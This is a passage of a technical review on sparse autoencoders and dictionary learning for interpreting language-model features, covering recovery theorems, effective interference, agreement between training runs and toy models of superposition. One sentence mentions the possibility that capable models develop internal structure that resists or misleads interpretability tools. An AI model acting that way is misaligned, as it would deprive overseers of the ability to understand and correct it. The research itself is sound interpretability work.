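A different relaxation allows coefficients to depend on each other within groups but not between them. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) studies such models, in which cross terms can be nonzero only within a group. This suits a hierarchy or circle of features that is independent of the other features. But a group must include every feature that depends on any of its members, and in text, topic and grammar probably link most features into one very large group.

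### Mostly arbitrary supports

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, allow almost any pattern of co-activation, provided that a few samples have random supports. Their semirandom model generates data as follows:

1. A fraction β of the samples have random supports. Each atom is active with probability about k/m, and knowing that a few others are active raises this probability by at most a constant factor.
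2. An adversary sees these supports and chooses k-sparse supports for all the other samples.
3. Each active coefficient receives an independent random value, symmetric around zero, with a magnitude between 1 and some constant.
4. Shuffling the samples hides which ones are random.

The adversary can only add true combinations of atoms, so in principle the extra samples add information about D. But when β is tiny, the adversary's samples can dominate every average. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan show that an earlier method based on fourth moments can fail in this case. If a group of atoms is usually active together, the method can return the sum of their directions.

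Their algorithm therefore checks each candidate direction v against individual samples x. If v is an atom, the absolute value of ⟨v, x⟩ is close to zero when the atom is inactive and at least about 1 when it is active. They prove that for a direction far from every atom, either too few of these values reach 1 or a noticeable share fall between the two ranges. The candidates are averages of the samples, weighted by their inner products with a few chosen samples. If the chosen samples are random samples that share an atom, the average is likely to point close to that atom. Many other choices give spurious directions, which the test discards.

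The algorithm recovers the whole dictionary, up to order and sign, to any inverse-polynomial accuracy. It runs in polynomial time, and the number of samples it needs grows polynomially with 1/β. Unlike the smoothed theorems, it requires D to have low coherence, an assumption that a single antipodal pair violates.

The theorem allows the number of active atoms to grow like √n divided by powers of three quantities: log m, the coherence times √n, and a measure of overcompleteness. For random directions in the running example, √n is 48, the coherence times √n is about 5.8, and the measure of overcompleteness is about 26. If the last two powers were 1, the limit would be 0.3 active atoms even before dividing by the power of log m. The theorem shows that recovery can be tractable when supports are correlated, but its guarantee does not cover an SAE of this size.

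The semirandom model also relies heavily on independent signs. A labrador gives p − c as often as p + c, so the parent and child are uncorrelated even though the child never appears alone. With non-negative codes, a labrador always gives p + c. Subtracting one activation from another would not restore the independent signs, because p and c would still have the same sign in nearly every difference that involves a labrador.

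### Whether text supplies the random samples

The random samples ensure that atoms appear in enough different combinations. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also give conditions that could replace them if computing time doesn't matter:

- If all active coefficients are +1 or −1, every set of three atoms must be active together in a non-negligible share of the samples. Pairs are not enough, and the paper constructs a counterexample.
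- For more general values, every atom must sometimes be active while any given small set of other atoms is inactive.

Ordinary text probably meets the second condition for many features, because words appear in many contexts. A strict hierarchy violates it, because a child feature is never active without its parent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still be possible in that case but is no longer guaranteed.

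Triples are rarer. If 50 of 16,384 atoms are active at random, a given triple appears about once in 35 million tokens. If only one token in a thousand had a random support, that rate would fall to about once in 35 billion.

Indirect evidence suggests that the supports are far from random. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that SAE latents are organised around common short sequences of tokens. In an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, single tokens activated 76 per cent of the latents. Most latents at that layer responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Latents that respond to the same token will tend to fire together whenever it appears, so the vocabulary determines much of the support.

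Researchers could add shuffled or deliberately odd text to an SAE's training data, which might break up associations between features that come from a shared topic. It would not separate features whose meanings are linked, because "labrador" would presumably still activate the dog feature in a random list of words. The model might also represent such text with features it rarely uses elsewhere.

### Effective interference in trained SAEs

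Dependence affects SAEs differently because they do not decompose tensors. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests this with five features in 20 dimensions, where one feature is correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with the correct average number of active latents, 2, recovered all five features perfectly. When the average was set to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each absorbed a component of the feature they were correlated with, positive or negative according to the sign of the correlation. In this toy model, dependence alone did no harm, but it determined which features the SAE mixed when the sparsity was wrong.

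Stronger co-occurrence can still prevent recovery. On synthetic features, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found a clear match between learned and true directions only when co-occurrence stayed below a threshold.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how atoms interact on real activations. They define the effective interference between two unit atoms as

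Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ.

Here ρ is the cosine similarity, π is the share of inputs on which both atoms are active, and M is the average product of their coefficients on those inputs. If M is 4, the interference is 0.002 both for atoms with a cosine of 0.5 that are active together on one token in a thousand and for atoms with a cosine of 0.05 that are active together on one token in a hundred.

The average squared length of a reconstruction is the sum of each atom's own contribution and the interference between all ordered pairs of atoms. Positive interference increases this average and negative interference reduces it, but the sign does not show whether the reconstruction is good.

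Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token. In SAEs whose encoder and decoder shared unit directions, the total squared cosine between those directions rose during training, while the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Pairs that were often or strongly active together ended up nearly perpendicular.

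They explain this with a calculation for two active atoms. A small gradient step of size η reduces their squared cosine by approximately

4ηρ²‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖².

This push occurs only on inputs where both atoms are active, so nothing comparable separates a pair that never fires together.

SAEs usually have separate encoder and decoder directions. In these SAEs, the positive and negative interactions together amounted to roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the reconstruction's squared length, and their net effect was roughly 15 to 25 per cent. Many atoms that fired together had positively aligned decoder directions, but each one's encoder direction was nearly perpendicular to the other's decoder direction. Much of the overlap therefore did not affect the encoder's output. In TopK SAEs, using separate directions also reduced the unexplained variance from 11.8 to 8.3 per cent.

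The paper also reports that the average rate of co-activation closely follows a formula derived for random supports. This match is not evidence that the supports are random, because the average over all pairs takes this value whenever exactly k latents are active on every input, whichever latents those are. Co-activation could be concentrated in a few pairs without changing the average.

### What unused overlap does to codes and tensors

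The reading along an active atom is

⟨dᵢ, x⟩ = zᵢ + Σ ρᵢⱼzⱼ,

where the sum covers only the other atoms active on that input. Coherence also counts pairs that are never active together. A standard guarantee for sparse coding allows fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active atoms, where μ is the coherence. One pair with a cosine of 0.9 lowers this limit to 1.06, even for inputs that activate neither member of the pair. Requiring RIP only for supports that occur would avoid this problem.

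The overlap can cause errors even if the two atoms never fire together. When one has a coefficient of 1, the other's reading is 0.9, and noise of length 0.22 in the worst direction can make them indistinguishable. Effective interference doesn't measure this risk because it is zero for any pair that never fires together. Still, the encoder only has to identify which atom is active. If both could be active in any proportion, it would have to divide the activation between them, and noise in the worst direction would produce an error in the code about 3.2 times as large as the noise.

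Mutual exclusion helps much less with a tensor, because the tensor averages over all inputs. It contains terms for both of two atoms with a cosine of 0.9 even if no input activates both, and s₂ is still 0.44. Mutual exclusion is also a form of dependence, so it adds cross terms. These are small for rare features. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of tokens with a coefficient of 1, the cross cumulants are about 1 per cent as large as each feature's own cumulant.

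The dog and labrador features, by contrast, often fire together but have perpendicular directions, so their effective interference is exactly zero. Their coefficients are still dependent, so the cross terms remain and the tensor method still returns the merged atom. Training that makes co-active atoms perpendicular therefore reduces interference without removing the dependence between their coefficients.

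Costa and Tolooshams measured how pairs of latents fire together using only the average product of their coefficients. Researchers could estimate the fourth-order cross cumulants for all 134 million pairs from the same codes. But if an SAE had already absorbed labradors into a merged atom, its dog and labrador latents would look mutually exclusive, and their estimated cross cumulants would be small even though the model's own features always fire together.

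## Recovery conditions for sparse autoencoders and what trained dictionaries show

The smoothed theorems concern tensor methods, which SAEs don't use. Gradient descent trains an SAE's encoder and decoder to reduce reconstruction error, and the encoder then computes each code in a single pass. The conditions for success could therefore be stricter or looser than the Gram test. For example, two mutually exclusive features with opposite directions fail that test at every order, but two non-negative latents can represent them perfectly. Several recent papers prove results about SAEs directly, and others train SAEs on artificial data whose true directions are known.

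### The optimal SAE for very sparse features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They assume that the true coefficients are non-negative and independent, that each is zero with probability S, and that no two atoms of the true dictionary have positive cosine similarity. They prove that as S approaches 1, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error and the encoder returns the true coefficients. As in the toy networks, features are then rarely active together, and the ReLU removes the negative interference.

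With several active features, the codes can be wrong even if the dictionary is right. In one example, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with true coefficients 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the encoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive. A better encoder would not help, because the two opposite atoms partly cancel in the activation itself.

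The assumption about directions is almost the reverse of what the tensor methods need. It allows exact antipodal pairs but forbids small positive cosines, which are harmless to a tensor decomposition. It also limits the running example to 4,608 atoms, twice the number of dimensions, instead of 16,384. Cui and colleagues tested their theory with 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 atoms could meet the assumption. The average number of true features per latent still fell as the features became sparser, so sparsity seems to help well beyond the cases the theorem covers.

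### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

Cui and colleagues also state that the optimal dictionary is unique for very sparse features if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. This cannot be true in general. A counterexample has four true atoms in a plane, pointing along the positive and negative axes, and an SAE whose four atoms are the same set rotated by 45°. Each opposite pair of latents returns the projection of x onto its axis, because one latent handles the positive part and the other the negative part. Together, the two pairs reconstruct every x exactly, as the true atoms do.

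This is the rotation problem again. Reconstruction error alone cannot exclude the rotated square, so the sparsity mechanism has to. An input with one active feature of strength 1 activates two rotated latents at 0.71 each, so both a penalty on the coefficients and a TopK SAE with k = 1 would favour the true atoms.

The same construction also undermines their more general claim that the true dictionary remains optimal without extreme sparsity if its atoms form antipodal pairs or polygons. If the true atoms form a triangle, an SAE with four latents can reconstruct every point of the plane by arranging its own atoms in a square, whereas an SAE that uses the triangle leaves an error whenever two features are active in unequal amounts.

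Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) reach the more cautious conclusion in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They allow separate encoder and decoder directions and small positive cosines, but they also assume independent features in the limit of extreme sparsity. The loss is then approximately a sum of the SAE's errors in reconstructing each feature when it is active alone. The true dictionary makes this sum small, but any SAE that reconstructs each feature's direction makes it zero, whichever latents it uses. They show a trained SAE with almost no error whose four directions are rotated away from the true ones.

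Tang and colleagues also prove that training can stall at worse solutions. For example, suppose there are two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), and the other never fires. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs neither. As long as it keeps firing for both, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the error. They call this a partial minimum and show that one exists for every division of the features among latents that gives some latent two or more features, provided an encoder can implement that division.

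A partial minimum does not necessarily trap training. In this example, the error is the same if both directions of the first latent point at any angle between the two features, so training could move through these equal-error solutions until the latent represents only one feature. The main problem is the dead latent, which receives no gradient and so never learns the other feature. Consistent with this, restarting dead latents during training lowered the final loss in the same paper's experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

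Their benchmark shows how much the training method matters when the feature directions are favourable. It has 1,000 independent features in 768 dimensions, each active on about 1 per cent of inputs, and the SAEs have 16,000 latents. A TopK SAE recovered 85 per cent of the features, while a ReLU SAE recovered none. The ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty was probably too weak, because it activated about 2,800 latents per input when only about ten features were active. Both SAEs were trained on data from the same feature dictionary, so the dictionary's geometry cannot explain the difference.

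### Training with adaptive biases

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that an SAE training algorithm recovers every feature if the data come from the paper's statistical model, in which each activation is a sparse, non-negative combination of features that outnumber the dimensions. During training, the algorithm adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent fires sparsely but does not die. The guarantee applies to the solution the algorithm finds rather than the best possible solution, and the paper presents it as the first such result for an SAE training algorithm.

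The proof begins with a very wide SAE, in which some latents start out usefully aligned with a feature by chance, and tracks how this alignment grows. It treats the input to each latent's nonlinearity as approximately Gaussian. This is reasonable if many weakly overlapping features contribute to the input, but a near-duplicate or opposite atom would add a large term that does not average out. The guarantee is therefore closer to theorems about random dictionaries than to smoothed analysis.

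The practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, achieved good reconstruction and learned consistent features across training runs when applied to language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. These results show the method is useful, but they do not test the theorem, because the true features of those models are unknown.

### RIP on the supports that occur

Nelson and colleagues avoid assumptions about true features altogether. They ask when two SAEs trained on the same data must agree, up to the order and sign of their latents. Their main condition, approximate RIP, applies only to combinations of atoms that the SAE uses:

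1. Draw two inputs independently and find the support of each one's code.
2. Take the union S of the two supports, which contains at most 2k atoms.
3. Require D to preserve the squared length of every code on S, whatever its signs, to within a factor of 1 ± δ.

A single δ < 1 must work for every pair of inputs that can occur. Ordinary RIP imposes the requirement on all sets of 2k atoms, including the many that no pair of inputs produces.

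The proof treats each support as a flat k-dimensional patch that approximates part of the data. If both SAEs reconstruct the same varied set of inputs well, a patch of one must lie close to a patch of the other. Two patches that share exactly one atom meet along that atom's direction, so matching the patches also matches the atoms. Approximate RIP keeps the angle between different patches large enough for their intersection to be well defined.

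The theorem also requires that every atom be the only one shared by some pair of observed supports, and that the coefficients on each support fill a region of positive volume. In the earlier hierarchy, every labrador support also contains the dog atom, so no two supports share only the labrador atom and the theorem does not apply. If the SAE has absorbed labradors into a merged atom, the dog latent is off on those inputs and this obstacle disappears. Two runs could then agree on the merged atom, although the model has no such direction. Nelson and colleagues therefore do not claim that agreement between runs shows that an SAE has recovered the true features.

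Approximate RIP and the Gram test give different results for several small arrangements of atoms. If each input activates at most one atom of a group, a union of two supports contains at most two atoms from the group, so the smallest possible δ for the group is the largest absolute cosine between two of its atoms.

| Arrangement, one atom active at a time | s₂ (order 5) | Smallest possible δ |
|---|---|---|
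| Three atoms at 120° | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Regular pentagon | 0 | 0.81 |
| Seven weekdays in a plane | 0 | 0.90 |
| Two atoms with cosine 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| Antipodal pair | 0 | 1 |

The pentagon and the weekdays fail at order 5 because their planes are crowded, but approximate RIP applies to two supports at a time, which together never contain more than two of these atoms. Crowded planes are therefore less of a problem for a method that works with individual inputs, although the margin for the weekdays is small.

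An exact antipodal pair, d and −d, fails both tests even if the two latents never fire on the same input. One input can activate d and another −d, and the union of the two inputs' supports then contains both. This matters in practice because trained SAEs have dense latents, and two latents that each fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens will often appear in the same union.

Nelson and colleagues handle this with the AbsTopK activation function, which lets one signed atom cover both directions. The theorem's matching ignores the atom's sign. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* instead keeps coefficients non-negative, on the grounds that reversing a feature often gives a different or contradictory concept.

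### How accurate the reconstruction must be

The theorem bounds the distance between matched atoms by a multiple of the reconstruction error ε, so two SAEs agree ever more closely as ε approaches zero. But it applies only if

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²),

on every input. Here ζ measures how varied the codes on one support are: it is the smallest singular value of a matrix of k such codes. For activations of length one, the most favourable case is δ = 0 and ζ = 1. With k = 40, the error must then be below 0.0066. At δ = 0.75, the limit is about 0.001, even with the best possible ζ.

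The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M have an average squared error of 0.15 to 0.18 on activations of length one, which corresponds to an error of about 0.4. This is about 60 times the most generous limit, so the theorem does not cover these SAEs, whatever their dictionaries look like.

For 4,096 latents and k = 40, the value of ζ that the proof guarantees is below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰, because the proof allows the second SAE to divide the inputs from one patch among all of the roughly 10⁹⁶ possible supports. As with the 2013 smoothed theorem, this figure reflects the proof more than the data, and real codes are surely much more varied than this worst case.

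Nelson and colleagues formalised the main steps of their proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Lean has verified the matching of atoms and the error bounds, but not the volume argument that supplies ζ. During the formalisation, they found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak and replaced it. The formal proof also showed that two of the paper's other assumptions were unnecessary for the bounds.

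### Measured overlap in trained dictionaries

Nelson and colleagues measured R, a simpler quantity than δ. For a set S of atoms, R is the average of (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of the atoms' matrix of cosines. These eigenvalues all equal 1 if the atoms are perpendicular. R also equals the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in S, averaged over the atoms in S. It resembles the Babel function from the sparse coding literature, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and any k others, but R is an average rather than a worst case.

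They computed R for the 2k latents with the largest values on one input before sparsification, a set they expect to be difficult. All SAEs had 4,096 latents, k = 40 and 768-dimensional activations. The iSAE (identifiable SAE) adds a penalty on R to the AbsTopK design, and the multistep iSAE replaces the one-pass encoder with five repeated steps. DINOv2 is a vision model, included only for comparison.

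| SAE | Squared error | R | Mean cosine of matched atoms, two seeds | Overlap of supports, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160M, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-160M, multistep iSAE | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 (vision), TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
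| DINOv2 (vision), iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected R is 79/768, or 0.103, close to the 0.098 to 0.106 that the SAEs reached on artificial data with random atoms. By this measure, the TopK dictionary for Pythia is about 1.8 times as crowded as random directions, and the iSAE dictionary is only slightly more crowded than random. The typical cosines differ little, at 0.048 for TopK, 0.038 for the iSAE and 0.036 for random directions.

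Nelson and colleagues do not report δ, and these averages do not determine it. On the same set of atoms, δ is at least √R, which is about 0.43 for TopK and 0.34 for the iSAE, but the true values are probably much higher. For 80 random directions, a standard estimate gives a δ of 0.75, although √R is only 0.32. If the eigenvalues in the trained dictionaries spread out in the same way, δ would be about 1.04 for TopK and 0.79 for the iSAE. The penalty on R could then determine whether a dictionary meets the condition on a typical input. The theorem requires the condition to hold for every pair of inputs, which is harder to satisfy.

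R can also miss antipodal pairs, the arrangement that matters most, because one such pair among 80 atoms adds only 0.025. The TopK dictionary's excess over random directions could therefore come from about three antipodal pairs per set or from mild overlap among many atoms. Mild overlap is more likely here, because R is the same for AbsTopK, which doesn't need opposite atoms.

### Agreement between training runs

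The results of two 2025 studies seem to conflict on how stable SAEs are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between random seeds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations.

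Much of the difference arises because the 30 per cent is a share of features, whereas 0.80 is an average similarity between matched atoms. An average of 0.80 could mean that every atom has a fairly good match, or that half of the atoms match perfectly and the other half have a cosine of 0.6 with their counterparts, which puts them 53 degrees apart. In the second case, about half of the features would be counted as shared.

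The SAEs also differ in size and type. A dictionary with 131,000 latents contains many rare ones, for which each run provides few examples, and it can split features or tile curves in more ways. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* lists SAEs with a penalty on the coefficients as consistent across runs and TopK SAEs as inconsistent, citing Paulo and Belrose for the sensitivity of TopK to the seed.

Neither figure measures how similar the codes are between runs. The TopK SAEs for Pythia in the table have an average cosine of 0.81, almost the same as the figure from Song and colleagues. But the overlap between their supports (latents active in both runs divided by latents active in either) is only 0.40. With 40 active latents in each run, about 23 are shared.

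Signed codes raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 shared latents. Adding the penalty on R then lowered the overlap to 0.53 on Pythia but raised it on DINOv2. So for the language model, stability improved because of negative coefficients, and better-conditioned atoms did not improve it further.

Nelson and colleagues also replaced the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that selects atoms one at a time to reduce the remaining error. On both models, the resulting supports were less consistent between runs than those from the SAEs' own encoders. If the dictionaries were well conditioned and nearly the same in both runs, a good sparse coding algorithm should have produced supports at least as consistent as the encoders did. Part of the agreement between SAEs may therefore come from the shared limitations of their encoders.

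Stability is a weaker property than correctness. If two runs produce different dictionaries, at least one has not recovered the true dictionary, but even matching dictionaries may contain the same error, as with the merged labrador atom. The GPT-2 SAE that met Dorrell's conditions could also contain such errors.

### Supplying the true dictionary

An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder picks the wrong atoms. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes with artificial data. The true dictionary is a random Gaussian matrix, and each input has k active features with coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In training, one chosen feature appears only with features from one half of the dictionary. In the test on new combinations, it appears only with features from the other half.

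FISTA, an iterative algorithm, can replace the encoder in computing each code. For a given D, it minimises the squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on the absolute coefficients. It repeatedly takes a step that lowers the error, then shrinks every coefficient towards zero. The result is scored by the correlation between each recovered coefficient and its true counterpart under the best one-to-one matching.

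Given the true dictionary, FISTA achieved a correlation of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations for dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 features, and at least 0.83 on new combinations. The activations therefore contain enough information to recover the codes almost perfectly.

The SAEs did much worse, with correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. Replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary usually made little difference, even after a search over λ. The learned atoms had about the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true atoms was only 0.2 to 0.35. The supports were also wrong. A ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents when ten features were active, and fewer than 1 per cent of those latents were correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3 per cent were correct. As in Bal's causal audit, whether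 a latent responds to its feature is a separate question from whether the atoms match.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning, not the encoder, is the bottleneck. Their TopK results with 100 features are an exception, because the dictionary was good and the encoder limited the result. The average cosine was 0.93, and FISTA with the TopK dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. In a separate experiment of the same size, the complete TopK SAE never exceeded about 0.45, even on familiar combinations. The paper is inconsistent about larger sizes. According to the text, the TopK advantage disappears, but a figure caption puts the cosine above 0.9 at every size.

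A poor encoder can also harm the dictionary during training. Gradient descent updates each atom using the encoder's codes, so an encoder that picks the wrong latents gives the decoder the wrong targets. Replacing the encoder after training cannot undo this. Experiments on artificial data by Nelson and colleagues support this explanation. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, AbsTopK SAEs with a one-pass encoder left a squared error of 0.318, and their matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.94 between seeds. The multistep iSAE had an error of 0.001 and a cosine of 0.999. An SAE trained by gradient descent can therefore learn a large random dictionary very consistently if it has a good enough encoder and enough data.

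The amount of data probably explains much of the contrast between the two papers. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training inputs for most comparisons. With 5,000 features and ten active in each input, each feature appeared about ten times. Nelson and colleagues trained on about 80 million artificial inputs, in which each feature appeared roughly 800,000 times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested a classical method that alternates between FISTA and updates to the dictionary. With 100 features, its correlation was about 0.5 when each feature appeared ten times and 0.98 when each appeared a hundred times. The method's failure with 5,000 features may therefore be due to too few examples rather than the size of the dictionary.

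In the smaller experiment, the SAEs still performed poorly with more data. As the number of inputs grew to 100,000, the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell below 0.1. In a toy example with three features, a larger encoder reconstructed the combinations from training almost perfectly but still assigned a new combination to the supports from training. An encoder can therefore learn which features usually occur together and rely on that instead of on the activation.

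### When geometry is to blame

The random dictionaries in these experiments are easier than any smoothed instance, because no adversary has chosen the atoms. In one setting that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used, with 100 random atoms in 47 dimensions, the standard estimate of s₂ is about 0.7, a comfortable margin. The coefficients are also close to independent. The SAEs failed under conditions that suit the tensor method well, so a smoothed guarantee for tensors cannot apply to SAEs without a further argument about their training.

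The classical restricted isometry property (RIP) condition does not explain the failure either. With ten active features, a unique code depends on sets of 20 atoms, and 20 random atoms in 47 dimensions typically have a δ of about 1.7. This is far above 0.41, the value below which basis pursuit is guaranteed to recover the code. FISTA nonetheless recovered the codes almost perfectly from the true dictionary, so codes can be easy to recover even when a dictionary does not meet this sufficient condition.

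Poor recovery in a language model is weak evidence that its features are arranged like a worst-case instance, because dead latents, a badly chosen penalty, too few examples of rare features or an encoder that depends on familiar combinations can also cause it. Better reconstruction does not identify the cause. On Pythia, the multistep iSAE had the lowest error of the four designs but the least agreement between seeds. Nelson and colleagues suspect a problem with optimisation, but curved or hierarchical features without a unique sparse dictionary could produce the same pattern.

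Downstream tests are also too coarse to distinguish these explanations. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found average accuracies of 95.8 per cent with codes from the classical method, 94.6 per cent with TopK SAE codes and 95.6 per cent with raw activations. The classical method's advantage over the SAE is consistent, but a classifier can combine many latents, so it can succeed even if no single atom is correct.

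Nelson and colleagues measured the effect of geometry by changing only the true directions, comparing uniformly random atoms with clustered ones drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. Clustering lowered the average cosine between seeds from 0.94 to 0.80 for AbsTopK SAEs with a one-pass encoder, and from 0.999 to 0.93 for the multistep iSAE. It also raised the iSAE's squared error from 0.001 to 0.04. Overlapping atoms thus made dictionary learning harder for both designs, but the iSAE was about as consistent across seeds on clustered atoms as the one-pass SAE was on random ones.

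## Whether random perturbation describes how real directions arise

The smoothed theorems all assume that each true direction has been given its own small random shift. Language models get their directions from training, and no training step is designed to add such a shift. Vijayaraghavan justifies the assumption with the intuition that, in most applications, the vectors in a decomposition are parameters of some model of the data and are unlikely to be in a worst-case configuration. For a trained network, this intuition holds only if training preserves random differences between directions.

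### Why exact coincidences should be rare

Training starts from random weights. For a smooth loss and a small enough step size, a gradient step is an invertible map, so it cannot map a continuous distribution of starting weights onto a set of measure zero. Exact coincidences therefore still have probability zero after any finite number of steps. Random batches add further variation, and real text is irregular. For example, no two months are mentioned equally often, and December is associated with Christmas.

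Some coincidences are also unstable. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) adds Gaussian disturbances to two-layer ReLU networks at points where training has stalled. It cites a proof by Safran and colleagues that splitting one neuron of such a network into two copies creates a direction of negative curvature in the copies' weights. After a disturbance, the network moves towards a lower loss and does not return to the stalled solution. The result shows that training can separate exact copies of a neuron, but it does not cover feature directions.

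No one chooses a language model's features to defeat a recovery algorithm, either. Bal cites a 2024 survey that raises a possible exception, in which increasingly capable models develop internal structure that resists or misleads the tools used to study them. Ordinary training does not directly reward such structure.

These arguments make exact coincidences unlikely, but the smoothed theorems also require a margin. *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* describes bad instances as isolated because most instances in a small ball around them are good. Bad dictionaries therefore take up little of the volume around them, but training could still reach one because it moves towards minima, which can be just as isolated, rather than sampling dictionaries by volume.

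### How gradient descent removes a shift

An antipodal pair in the toy network shows how this can happen. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derive a closed formula for the loss when exactly one feature is active on each input. For four features in a plane, with unit atoms and zero biases, it reduces to

L = (1/6) Σ max(0, dᵢ · dⱼ)²,

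where the sum covers the six pairs of atoms. Two perpendicular antipodal pairs give a loss of zero. No other arrangement does, because four directions in a plane can avoid acute angles only by forming a square.

If the atom (0, 1) tilts by a small angle ε towards (1, 0), its inner product with (1, 0) becomes sin ε and the loss rises to sin²ε/6. The slope of the loss is about ε/3, so if the other atoms stay fixed, a gradient step of size η multiplies the tilt by about 1 − η/3. With η = 0.3 and an initial tilt of 5.7°, which corresponds to ρ = 0.1, the tilt falls below 0.1° after 39 steps and below a billionth of its original size after 200.

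If all four atoms can move, they form a square again, rotated by ε/4 from the original. The rotation doesn't change the cosines between atoms, so the shift has no lasting effect on the Gram test.

In exact arithmetic, the tilt never reaches zero, so the pair never becomes antipodal, but the margin shrinks exponentially during training. Random initialisation therefore supports generic position much better than it supports a smoothed instance. Random batches add no noise, because the square reconstructs every input exactly and the gradient is zero on every batch. Inputs with two active features would bring back some noise.

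Gradient descent restores the square because its four features fill the plane. With only two features in the plane, any angle of at least 90° gives zero loss, so training doesn't change it. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) describes how gradient descent generally corrects a small disturbance along the non-degenerate directions of a minimum, where the loss curves upwards, but not along the flat ones. A language model may have many flat directions. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a positive inner product adds to the loss only if it exceeds the size of the negative bias, so slightly overlapping atoms can drift without increasing the loss.

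Training in small networks also tends to settle near regular shapes. Chen and colleagues prove that the regular pentagon, hexagon, heptagon and octagon are non-degenerate critical points, up to rotation, when the number of features equals the number of vertices. With six features, the pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and the hexagon 0.048, and training often stays near one polygon before moving suddenly to another with lower loss. Different random starts can therefore end in the same few shapes. The shapes also depend on the objective. Shi and colleagues note that a quadratic objective favours one large superposed block where the ReLU network forms small polytopes.

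For *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 larger toy networks, with 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions. The feature dimensionalities added up to nearly the number of dimensions, which is the largest total possible. Random directions of equal length would reach only two thirds of this maximum in 512 dimensions, so training moves the atoms away from random positions. The difference would be smaller in the running example, where random directions reach 88 per cent of the maximum.

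At the exact maximum, the features split into groups in perpendicular subspaces. Each group forms a tight frame, meaning that the sum of dᵢdᵢᵀ over the group is a multiple of the identity on its subspace. If we know every atom in a group except one, we can work out the last one up to its sign. The smoothed proofs fix all the other atoms and rely on the randomness that remains in the last, so their assumption fails here. Their conclusion can still hold, and recovery may still be possible, since the triangle is a tight frame with an s₂ of 0.87.

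It is unclear whether gradient descent restores these frames after a disturbance. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the subspaces stop moving when the frame is symmetric and all features are equally sparse. But a stationary arrangement can be unstable, and they only hypothesise that this one is stable. They also found that features were less confined to single subspaces when sparsity was high, as it is in language models.

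### Shapes that the data determine

The data can produce the same shape in every training run, as symmetric word statistics do for the months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this result to much more general symmetries. If a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words unchanged, the group determines the form of the words' embeddings. For example, a spherical symmetry reproduces the arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had found in large language models. Such a shape should persist when the model is retrained with new initial weights.

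Real text breaks these symmetries, and the resulting displacements can improve the atoms' positions. But these displacements recur in every run on the same text, and they are likely to be correlated between atoms. For example, Christmas affects December together with many other winter words. The theorems give no guarantee for such displacements, even large ones.

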